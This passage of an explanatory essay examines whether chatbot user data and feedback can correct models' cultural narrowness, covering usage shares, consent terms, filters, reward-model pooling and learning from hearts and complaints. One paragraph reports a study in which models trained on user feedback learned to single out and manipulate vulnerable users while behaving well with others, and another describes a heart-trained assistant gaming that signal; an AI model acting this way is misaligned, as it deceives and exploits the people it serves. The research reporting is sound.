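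Anthropic publishes figures on each country's share of Claude use. In September 2025, it reported that the United States accounted for 21.6% of use, about five times its share of the world's population. India ranked second, with 5.8%, in a sample of 975,160 conversations from one week that November. Anthropic reported that by January 2026 the top five countries were the US, India, Japan, the UK and South Korea.

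India owes its place to its large population. Anthropic also divides each country's share of use by its share of the world's working-age population, so that a score of 1 means average use per person. India scored 0.28 and came 98th of 116 countries, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage, but leads in coding* (2026). Within India, Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi account for over half of use, which Anthropic links to the location of the IT industry. A developer that trained on these conversations would get far more of them from programmers in Bengaluru than from farmers in Bihar.

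### Who the users are within a country

A country's users may also be younger and more male than its population. People aged 18 to 24 send the largest share of India's ChatGPT messages, and OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* describes a gender gap that is only beginning to narrow. Worldwide, people with typically female names now account for most use. But among the countries OpenAI compared, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali had the highest shares of use by people with typically male names.

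The closest look at individual conversations from poorer countries is *How People Use ChatGPT*, published in September 2026. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a platform that pays people for small online tasks. Participants exported their entire ChatGPT history, ran a program on their own device to remove names and contact details, and uploaded the rest. This produced 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026.

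| Country | Participants | Men | Median age | Median conversations per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 77.2% | 25 | 51 |
| Nigeria | 243 | 53.1% | 30 | 91 |
| Brazil | 246 | 44.7% | 32 | 62 |
| Pakistan | 206 | 75.7% | 24 | 55 |

These figures describe people who do paid online tasks and were willing to sell their chat history. Many are students, and the sample excludes people who use AI only through WhatsApp or a search engine. The study therefore can't show that three-quarters of Pakistan's ChatGPT users are men. But OpenAI's analysis of first names also suggests a male skew in India and Pakistan, so the skew is probably real even if its size is uncertain. Only 50 of the 206 Pakistani participants were women and only 33 were over 35, so a model that learned about Pakistani marriage from this group would learn mostly from young men.

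What the participants wrote is more encouraging for people who expect deployment to correct the model's cultural narrowness. Personal matters made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan, and self-reflection stood out in Brazil. One participant in India, in their early twenties, described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. Few surveys would produce such a question, and the conversation also included the circumstances that make it hard to answer.

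People also disclosed more as they got used to ChatGPT. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of conversations in which the user mainly expressed feelings or views rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points between each person's first three active months and their last three. By the end of the period, such conversations were about a fifth of the total in each country.

Some people contribute far more conversations than others. The middle half of participants had between 15 and 193 each. If a developer drew conversations at random, a person at the top of that range would count about thirteen times as much as one at the bottom. To represent Pakistani users rather than the heaviest users in Pakistan, the developer would have to sample people first and then take a similar number of conversations from each.

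### Whose conversations a company may use

A company's terms determine whether it can train on a conversation. OpenAI may train on individuals' interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure required by EU law. Individual accounts include the free plan and the Go plan, through which OpenAI offers cheap access in poorer countries. Offering this access therefore also gives OpenAI more conversations that it may train on.

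Anthropic uses a conversation for training if the user has opted in or submitted it as feedback, or if it was flagged for breaking the usage policy. If someone never touches the settings or the feedback button, OpenAI can train on their conversations, but Anthropic can train only on those that are flagged. These rules could change the mix of countries in the training data if people in some places are more likely to opt in or out. OpenAI gives no opt-out rates by country in its EU disclosure or its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

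OpenAI's usage statistics may hide such differences. The sample behind the figures it published in early 2026 excluded users who had opted out of training, users under 18, and deleted conversations. That makes the sample a better guide to the data OpenAI may train on than to everyone who uses ChatGPT. In these figures, a country where many people opt out would look like one where people send fewer messages.

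### Meta and European data

Meta's dispute with privacy campaigners in Europe shows how the law can determine whose data a model learns from. In June 2024 Meta was preparing to train the next version of Llama, its family of language models, on Europeans' public posts. NOYB, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to 11 national regulators, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. Meta paused the plan while regulators clarified the law. At the time, Meta's AI assistant was available in the United States and 13 other countries, but not in Europe.

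In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion that Meta took as confirming that its original approach was legal. Meta launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025 and announced in April that it would resume training, as Fortune (2025) reported. From 27 May it planned to train on adults' public posts and comments, including old ones, and on their exchanges with the assistant.

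Meta wanted its models to learn dialects, very local knowledge and how different countries use humour and sarcasm, so that they would reflect European cultures better. It did not train them on private messages unless someone in the chat shared those messages with its AI. This limits what the models can learn about families in mourning, who may say little about their loss in public posts.

Europeans could refuse only part of this. Meta relied on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent but gives people a right to object. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) explained in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) how that right worked. Anyone could object through a form, without giving a reason. The objection applied only to future training, because nobody can yet remove one person's influence from a trained model. It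 also didn't cover photos of that person on somebody else's account. People couldn't object to training on their conversations with the chatbot, so the only way to withhold that deployment data was not to use the assistant.

GZERO Media's *Your Facebook and Instagram posts are now AI-training data* reports that a Meta executive told Australian legislators the company trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. Europeans could opt out, the article notes, but users elsewhere had fewer choices. Strong privacy law may therefore shrink Europe's share of the training data and increase that of countries with weaker protection. This would make the data less European at the expense of people who had less say in whether their posts were used.

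Meta's announcement included no measure of cultural understanding and no target, so outsiders could not use it to check whether the training worked. Only Meta could train the two versions of the model that a convincing test would need, one with the European data and one without. The test would compare them on questions written by people in each country.

Europe is also an odd choice if the goal is to fix the worst cultural gaps. In Tao and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's models were already close to Protestant Europe and far from Jordan. Meta said it had trained its models on such data in other regions since launch, but it made its public case for cultural training in Europe, where it had regulators to satisfy.

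### What filters keep

Developers clean their data before training. OpenAI, for example, filters GPT-6 Astra's data for quality and safety and removes some personal information. It does not report how much data each filter discards or which countries lose the most data.

A filter can unintentionally remove more text from one country than from another. Many Indians and Pakistanis type Hindi or Urdu in Latin letters, or switch between languages within a message. Common language-detection software often mislabels such text, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used the software only to separate English from everything else. A developer that discarded text its software couldn't identify would lose messages written in a way that is normal in both countries.

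Such a filter would also remove a larger share of the most revealing conversations, those in which people express themselves. In India, 89% of conversations in which people wanted a task done were in English, compared with 69% of expressive ones. The figures for Pakistan were 87% and 74%. Most of the difference comes from the subjects people discuss in each kind of conversation, since the typical gap within a single topic was under one percentage point, but a language filter would have the same effect whatever the cause.

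Privacy filters pose a harder problem because they can work as intended and still remove useful information. When a user lists symptoms and then asks about a new medicine, those personal details make the answer specific. The same is true when a widow explains who lives in her house and what each of them expects of her. If a filter removes those details to protect her, only a generic question about grief reaches training.

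Safety filters can discard whole conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) uses Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in return for free chatbot access. The released version leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. This is a sensible precaution, but if a classifier is less accurate in Urdu than in English, it may throw out more harmless Urdu arguments about religion or family.

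An invented example shows how much uneven filtering could matter. Suppose that a country supplies 12% of all conversations, which is a plausible figure for India and ChatGPT. Half of its conversations survive the filters, compared with 90% of everyone else's. Its share of what remains is:

(0.12 × 0.5) / (0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.852 ≈ 7%

The loss comes entirely from the difference between the two survival rates. If the filters discarded half of everybody's conversations, the country would keep its 12% share. The developer could restore the balance by counting each of the country's surviving conversations 1.8 times (0.9 divided by 0.5), but this wouldn't bring back the kinds of conversation the filters removed. If they removed conversations that mix Hindi and English, the extra weight would go to Indians who write standard English.

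### How much the surviving conversations count

User conversations are only part of the training data. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra on web pages, material from partners, examples made by professionals, and text generated by its own earlier models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. If conversations made up a tenth of the data at some stage of training, the country in the example would supply 0.7% of the data at that stage. Developers then weight ratings again when they pool them to train a reward model.

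OpenAI doesn't publish its proportions, but researchers can examine public datasets of the same kinds. For their June 2026 study of the culture funnel, Sahu and colleagues used a language model to label 5.6 million items by whether they contained cultural material and, if so, what kind.

| Type of data | Dataset | Share with cultural content | What the model labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | CulturaX | 65% | Whole documents |
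| Instruction data | Dolci Instruct | 12% | Prompts only |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback | 18% | Prompts only |
| Reasoning data | OpenThoughts | Under 1% | Prompts only |
| User conversations | ShareLM | 24% | Users' messages only |

The share doesn't fall steadily across the training stages, since it is higher in preference data than in instruction data. The large drop from 65% to 12% is also partly due to the method, because a web page of several thousand words is more likely to mention a festival or a country than a one-line prompt is. Sahu and colleagues reasoned that a prompt with cultural content should get an answer with cultural content too. But a good answer might also need plenty of cultural content when the prompt has no cultural marker, as in "I'm struggling with a loss".

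Their breakdown by subject suggests that the emphasis on mathematics and technical work accounts for roughly a quarter of the drop. Mathematics supplies over 40% of the labelled instruction data and almost none of the pretraining text. If the instruction data covered subjects in the same proportions as the pretraining text, and each subject kept its cultural share from the instruction data, about 26% of the instruction data would be cultural instead of 12%. The rest of the drop occurs within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, the cultural share falls from 88% to 49%. Labelling only the prompts could explain some or all of the drop within subjects, so the study gives better evidence of a shift towards technical subjects than of a fivefold drop in cultural content.

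It is fairer to compare datasets labelled in the same way. Among these, real users' messages had twice the cultural share of instruction data, which supports the view that deployment data can add something curated data lacks. PRISM and Aya, two datasets that researchers deliberately built with contributors from many countries, had even higher shares, at 50% and 68%.

The "cultural" label was applied broadly, however. It covered 95% of translation requests, including one to put a fantasy battle between a knight and a "Crescent King" into Brazilian Portuguese. That request contains nothing about how Brazilians live. People who checked a subset of the labels also often disagreed with one another. Agreement between the labelling model and the human majority on cultural categories ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.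 The data were all public, so the mix used to train a commercial model may be quite different.

### Which places the data describe

The places in cultural material are as unevenly distributed as the amounts. India was the most common location in both the pretraining and the instruction data that Sahu and colleagues labelled. Only one African and one South American location made the top 50 in the pretraining text. In the Arabic portion of that text, Egypt accounted for 19% of the cultural documents with an identifiable location and Saudi Arabia for 11%, followed by Morocco, Iraq and Syria. A model trained on Arabic text may therefore learn Egyptian mourning customs and suggest them to a family in Amman.

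These figures are based on where a text is set, not who wrote it, so an American's travel blog about Rajasthan counts towards India. Adding more languages brought in more places but stopped raising the overall share of cultural content, and translation alone added no cultural diversity.

Image datasets have a similar skew. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, searched the captions and accompanying text in five large image collections for countries, nationalities and cities. The United States came first in four of them, with 14% to 21% of the references they could assign to a country. In the fifth, it was narrowly behind Iceland. Europe, North America and Oceania together accounted for 61% to 77% of these references in every collection.

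How often the captions referred to a country correlated at 0.78 with its share of the world economy, and less closely with its share of world population. Adding languages helped only in part. When Nayeem and Rafiei compared English captions from Wikipedia with French, German, Spanish and Japanese ones, the American share fell from 20% to 8.5%, but the ten largest economies still accounted for more than half of the references. The counts include only what people chose to mention, so they miss a photograph of a Lagos street if its caption names no place. Still, the pattern fits Qi and colleagues' finding that national wealth is the best predictor of how well a model's answers match a country's values.

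Web text has a similar imbalance. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while languages spoken mainly in poorer countries have fewer than their number of speakers would suggest, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*. Conversations from a billion users could in principle offset this, but only if developers gave them enough weight in training.

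The tests that developers use may push the weighting the other way. Nayeem and Rafiei examined spellings, dates, times and units in 11 well-known text benchmarks, and between 62% and 94% of those they could classify followed American conventions. When they rewrote a small sample of correct answers to one reading test with a different spelling or date format, the official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33%. A developer that chose its data mix by such scores would have a reason to prefer American text.

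### What developers would have to publish

The EU's AI Act already requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. They must state whether they trained on user interactions and describe the services involved, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. An early draft of the official form also asked about the regions and demographics represented in the data, according to Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template*. The form OpenAI completed in September 2026 has a field for languages and an open one for other characteristics. OpenAI described the data as multilingual, with strong English coverage, but gave no percentages. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) named several languages, including Basque and Breton, also without percentages.

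The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and another 46 models for which the lab couldn't find one. The lab gave the summaries for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark a D+ for usefulness. It gave an A+ to those from Pleias, a small developer, and for the Swiss public model Apertus, so a useful summary is possible, at least for developers with less to keep secret. The EU began enforcing the requirement in August 2026.

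Open Future, which campaigns for openness in technology, has proposed most of what is missing. Its *AIA transparency template blueprint v.2.0* (2024) asked developers to estimate the proportions of their data by language and region where feasible, and to explain their filters, including the cut-off points. In its comments on the EU draft, it added that people can't judge a dataset's effect without knowing whether the developer used it in pretraining or fine-tuning.

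For deployment data, this would mean publishing four numbers for each country and major language: how many conversations users produced, how many the company was allowed to train on, how many survived the filters, and what share of each training stage they made up after weighting. A breakdown by age and gender, where the company can estimate them, would show whether Pakistan's share came mostly from young men. OpenAI already estimates its users' countries, classifies their languages, and adds statistical noise to its published figures to protect individuals, so it could do the same for these numbers. A researcher in Amman could then see whether Jordanians are missing because few of them use the product, because many opt out, or because a filter discards what they write.

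## What user feedback can and cannot reveal

Even if a developer published figures showing that every society had a fair share of the training data, a widow in Amman might still have no effect on the model. She can rate only the replies the model shows her, and the developer pools her ratings with those of people who want something else.

### The replies on offer

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first problem with the message "I'm struggling with a loss." If a model almost never generates a religious reply, the developer can't learn from user feedback that anybody wanted one.

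Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tried to measure how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast or for help talking to one's mother, and picked the best of four replies. One was the ordinary reply of Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers chose the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. For 70% of the prompts, the values came from one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

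A secular or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A person's position on each axis was their average score. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models, and used GPT-4o to score the answers against the same balanced reply. GPT-4o matched the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time.

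In English, almost all the models' scores were in the secular, self-expression quarter of the chart. Zhang and colleagues counted people as matched if their scores on both axes were at least as high as the lowest-scoring model's. The models matched 41% of people by this measure. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-minded than any of the 21 models.

The 41% is less reliable than it looks because the main analysis leaves out every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama reply. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. All these rates are above the 25% expected by chance, so many people were happy with the default, though fewer in India. Each person saw about seven prompts per axis, so without these choices a typical American's score on an axis depends on about three answers. Scores based on so few answers would vary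 widely even if everyone had the same leanings, so the survey probably overstates how much people within a country differ.

The scores also had a similar distribution in all five countries, with most people near the middle, which the earlier audits would not predict. Zhang and colleagues suspect that prompts about holidays and productivity don't bring out the disagreements over God and abortion that separate countries on the map. A user's country may therefore be a poor guide to the reply they would prefer to an everyday request.

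### A 4% chance per reply

The results on candidate responses don't depend on these human scores. Developers usually get candidates by running a model several times independently on the same prompt. Averaged across the models, 15% of four-candidate sets contained at least one traditional reply, and 30% contained at least one survival reply.

If *p* is the chance that a single reply is traditional, the chance of at least one in four independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. Setting this equal to 0.15 gives:

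*p* = 1 − 0.85^(1/4) ≈ 0.04

Each try therefore has about a 4% chance of producing a traditional reply and, by the same calculation, about an 8.5% chance of producing a survival reply. A user choosing between two replies would have the chance to pick a traditional one only about 8% of the time. Chatbots usually show a single reply, and a thumbs-down on a secular answer doesn't reveal which other answer the user had in mind.

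A developer could generate more candidates, but it would take 23 tries to have a 60% chance of at least one traditional reply. That figure assumes every prompt has the same 4% chance of producing one on each try. If some prompts often produce traditional replies and others never do, extra tries help less overall, and they don't help at all with the prompts that never do. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, also did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

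Zhang and colleagues used a simpler method, asking one model for four replies at once and telling it that these should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply in the set makes a second of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply from 30% to 53%. For example, GPT-4o's four ordinary replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When told to vary its replies, it also produced one suggesting five minutes of work first and one defending conversation for its own sake.

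The next experiment tested whether models learn more from such candidates. It used prompts from PRISM, the multinational dataset, with three sets of candidates: ordinary replies from one model, ordinary replies from 21 models, and deliberately varied replies from one model. GPT-4o, rather than people, picked the reply in each set that best expressed a given value. The researchers then tried to teach that value to two Llama models in four ways:

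- They put ten examples of chosen replies in the prompt.
- With supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the chosen replies.
- With direct preference optimization (DPO), they made chosen replies more likely relative to rejected ones.
- With group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, they had the model generate several new replies and rewarded the better ones.

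The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the larger model's new replies more traditional than its original ones, where 50% means no change.

| Method | Ordinary replies, one model | Ordinary replies, 21 models | Varied replies, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

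Varied replies from one model worked much better than ordinary replies from 21 models. The pattern was similar for survival values, where the three training methods reached 78% to 88% with varied replies and at most 62% without them. Examples in the prompt barely worked for those values, and when the examples used varied replies, the smaller model became less survival-minded than before.

Because GPT-4o both chose the replies and judged the results, the experiment isolates the effect of the candidates well. But it shows only that a model can learn GPT-4o's idea of tradition, which may differ from the widow's. The model also writes all the options. When asked for diverse values, it may well suggest prayer but could still leave out the widow's waiting period. In a smaller preliminary study with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues invited participants to describe the reply they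 wanted if none of the options fitted. These descriptions can reveal a missing option, which choosing among the replies cannot, but they take users much more effort.

The language of the conversation also affects which replies people see. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models mostly kept to secular and self-expression values, but in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. Llama 3.1 8B's English introduction to an essay on Wikipedia was about inclusivity and civic engagement, while its Hindi introduction emphasized that Wikipedia is free and saves time. Indians who write to a chatbot in English may therefore see a narrower range of values than those who write in Hindi. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample, even conversations where Indians expressed feelings or views were mostly in English.

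Meta used varied candidate responses to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's explanation of the choice. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where people disagree. The annotators are less representative than the survey sample because all of them needed some English and 69% of those in India were men.

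These data are local, but a company could also show varied replies to its ordinary users. Many users would then get replies they liked less than the default, so the company has a commercial reason not to do this often.

### Pooling people who disagree

Now suppose that the widow does see both replies and picks the religious one. The developer adds her choice to everyone else's and trains a reward model, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. This gives each reply a score, *r*, and predicts that a rater will prefer reply A to reply B with probability:

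P(A over B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

The predicted split of choices depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that 73% of choices will go to the higher-scoring reply. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Suppose that 80% of raters favour the secular reply and choose it nine times in ten. The other 20% favour the religious reply just as consistently. The secular reply then wins this share of all comparisons:

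0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The reward model has to score the secular reply 1.05 points higher to predict 74%, since ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05. If it had learned from the majority alone, it would have scored that reply 2.20 points higher, and from the minority alone, 2.20 points lower. The pooled score represents a mild preference for the secular reply that neither group has.

| Share of raters who favour the religious reply | Comparisons won by the secular reply | Lead of the secular reply in points |
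|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 |

Doubling the minority's share of the data from 20% to 40% cuts the secular reply's lead by more than two-thirds, but that reply still scores higher. If the developer trains the model to give everyone the highest-scoring reply, the widow will keep getting the secular one until people like her are the majority of raters.

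In practice, training is usually less absolute, because developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The odds of a secular reply over a religious one are then the original odds multiplied by e^(lead/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty. If both replies started out equally likely and *β* is 0.1, a lead of 1.05 makes the odds about 35,000 to 1, while a lead of 0.32 makes them about 25 to 1. The larger minority therefore raises the frequency of the religious reply to about once in 26 conversations, but the reply appears at random, so a secular user in Stockholm is as likely to get it as the widow.

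The 50% threshold also depends on both groups being equally consistent. If the secular 80% chose their favoured reply 60% of the time and the religious 20% chose theirs 95% of the time, the secular reply would win 49% of comparisons, and the default for everybody would be the reply favoured by a fifth of the raters.

### Hidden context

The reward model makes this mistake because its training data doesn't show who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers are well off and prefer other information to details of the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students pay for college, so the chatbot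 learns to mention the grant less. This saves richer students a few lines of reading, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford to study.

A comparison shows which reply somebody preferred but not how much was at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always work out from comparisons alone which reply is best for people on average, even with unlimited data. To do that, a developer needs another kind of information, such as how much each person stands to gain or lose.

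They also proved that when hidden context is present, a standard reward model ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each reply by the average share of comparisons it wins against the other candidates. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. A reply's score depends on which other replies are in the set, and this connects pooling with the first problem.

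For example, three replies to the message about a loss might be a secular one, a mixed one that mentions both prayer and a counsellor, and one consisting of scripture. Suppose that 60% of raters rank them in that order, while 40% prefer the mixed reply, then scripture, then the secular one. If the developer offers only the secular and mixed replies, the secular one wins 60% of the time and becomes the default. If the developer adds scripture, which nobody ranks first, the mixed reply becomes the default even though no rater's preferences have changed. The secular reply still wins 60% of its comparisons, but the mixed reply has an average win rate of 70% because it wins all of its comparisons with scripture and 40% of those with the secular reply.

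With more than two candidates, a minority can therefore change the default, depending on which other replies are in the set. This also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like the mixed reply least, the secular reply would win again.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested it on data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, with no labels to tell them apart. In one version, the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the mixture, a drop that exposed the hidden disagreement. The same method could alert a developer that people are divided over replies to grief, but someone would still have to find out that faith divides them.

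A fuller solution is to include each rater's group in the reward model's input. The model can then learn a lead of 2.20 points for one group and −2.20 for the other, even though the minority has fewer raters. But the chatbot then needs the same information when it answers. Country is a weak substitute if preferences vary as much within countries as Zhang and colleagues found, and the widow's message doesn't mention her religion. The chatbot would have to get that from a setting, from her earlier conversations or by asking her.

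In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model summarize each WildChat user's earlier conversations as a short "persona". A reward model then scored replies for that particular person. The resulting models were better at personalization and at following instructions than models trained with one set of scores for everybody. The researchers also counted preferences across 5,000 users, and these mostly concerned style. For example, 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted beginner-level ones. A persona could also include someone's faith or family situation, but success with tone and detail doesn't show that the method would handle those well.

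Personal context can also help a model manipulate users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models to win positive feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A chatbot that can infer from someone's messages that she is devout may also be able to infer that she is lonely and easy to please.

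### Hearts and thumbs

Most users never compare two replies. They leave an occasional thumb or heart rating, rephrase a request, complain, or stop replying.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tested training its assistant on hearts from users. Users can press on a reply to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, and combined its scores with scores for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the assistant, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

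| Weight on hearts in training | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Training on live signals works in the narrow sense that users gave more hearts, though the 28% rise amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The replies became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People often add a heart as they end a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and before the user had finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This would serve the widow badly, since a question is one of the few ways the assistant could find out what kind of help she wants.

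The training data also treated every reply without a heart as a negative example. If people in one country rarely use hearts, even for replies they like, the reward model learns mostly from the tastes of people who use them often. This could skew the result even if every country supplied the same number of conversations. OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025 shows that such problems extend beyond Meta.

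### Complaints and corrections

A written reply can contain something that none of the candidate responses included. If the assistant suggests that the widow take a trip, she can answer that she is in her waiting period and has to stay at home. But such messages are uncommon. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% expressed no view of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

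Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from follow-ups without any ratings. They show the model its original conversation together with the user's next message, and calculate how likely each word of its earlier reply would have been if it had known what the user was going to say. For each word (strictly, each token, which can be part of a word), the training signal is:

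signal = log(probability with the user's next message ÷ probability without it)

Words that look worse in hindsight get a negative signal, so training makes them less likely. In the widow's case, the words suggesting a trip would probably get a negative signal.

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat. One of them, Qwen3-8B, improved slightly on every test. For example, its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on a test of general chat quality but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. These tests don't measure whether advice fits the values of the person asking. The researchers also tested how well models adapt to individual users, but only with simulated users.

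Other results are less encouraging. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the results. With complaints from WildChat, one model's score on a set of short questions rose from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10, but its score on longer and harder questions fell from 28.0 to 23.4. They suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. They also found that the prompts before praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users thank a model for breaking its rules.

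Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such studies underrate feedback because of how they measure success. They asked models to revise replies from real English conversations. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the user's feedback and 70% without it. The smaller one fixed it in 53% with feedback and 26% without. But when only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The exact rates are uncertain because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on the real conversations. Agreement was much better in a parallel test with planted errors, where feedback also helped. All these figures are for revising a reply with the feedback in view, which is easier than training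 the next model to get it right without feedback.

The step in this study that matters most for cultural values came before the test, when Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model discard feedback that shouldn't apply to every user who asks the same question. Only 48% of the feedback remained. As an example of what to discard, they describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. Discarding this makes sense if the aim is a single default, since most people who ask for pasta aren't vegans. But the same rule would discard the Muslim widow's complaint before anyone counted it, because most people who mention a loss aren't Muslim widows.

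Anyone filtering feedback also has to decide which complaints are justified. Peng and colleagues found 572 cases in which users had objected to a refusal that another language model classified as correct. They changed those labels, about 0.3% of their 186,000 examples. The change raised how often the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%, but lowered its accuracy at recognizing that a harmless request deserved an answer from 97% to 72%. Societies disagree about which questions on sex, religion or politics a chatbot should refuse, and a few hundred decisions about which complaints are justified can change how a model treats all such questions.

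The same study gives some support to the hopeful view. When Peng and colleagues kept the amount of data constant but drew it from ten times as many users, the reward models improved. They didn't count how many countries the users came from, and they used a general test, so it is unclear whether including people from more societies would improve the models further.

Abandoned conversations are the hardest to interpret. The widow may close the app because the reply comforted her, because it offended her, or because her mother-in-law came in. Han and colleagues mention continued use as another possible signal, but warn that long-term measures, such as whether people come back, are harder to predict from individual replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues could learn nothing from conversations that ended after one reply, which were about 6,000 of the 20,000 they started with. If people who find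 a chatbot foreign tend to leave without replying, the data for this method comes mainly from people who found the chatbot worth arguing with.

### A test of this step

A developer could find out how much of this matters by training several versions of one model on feedback from the same people. It would recruit users in countries far from the models' default, such as Jordan and Nigeria, and in some close to it, such as Sweden. They would use the chatbot for their own purposes for a few months, in whatever language they liked. The versions would differ only in the feedback used to train them:

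- ratings of ordinary replies, pooled
- ratings of deliberately varied replies, pooled
- ratings of varied replies, with context about each user
- follow-up messages, including complaints that apply only to some users

Other people from the same countries would then bring their own messages and choose between replies from the original model and each new version, without knowing which was which. If they liked neither, they could write the reply they had wanted. People would have to judge the replies because AI judges often missed the corrections users had asked for. The developer would report results separately for religious and secular people within each country, because an average could hide a loss for the smaller group.

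If the first version did better with devout Jordanians and no worse with secular Jordanians and Swedes, ordinary ratings would be enough for this step. If only the second or third did, feedback from abroad could still correct the model, but the developer would have to change which replies users see or what the model knows about those users. If only the fourth did, the useful information would be in the complaints that current filters discard. If people kept writing in the same missing advice with every version, choosing among the model's replies would not be enough, and someone would have to teach it something new.

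## Whether training on local data carries over

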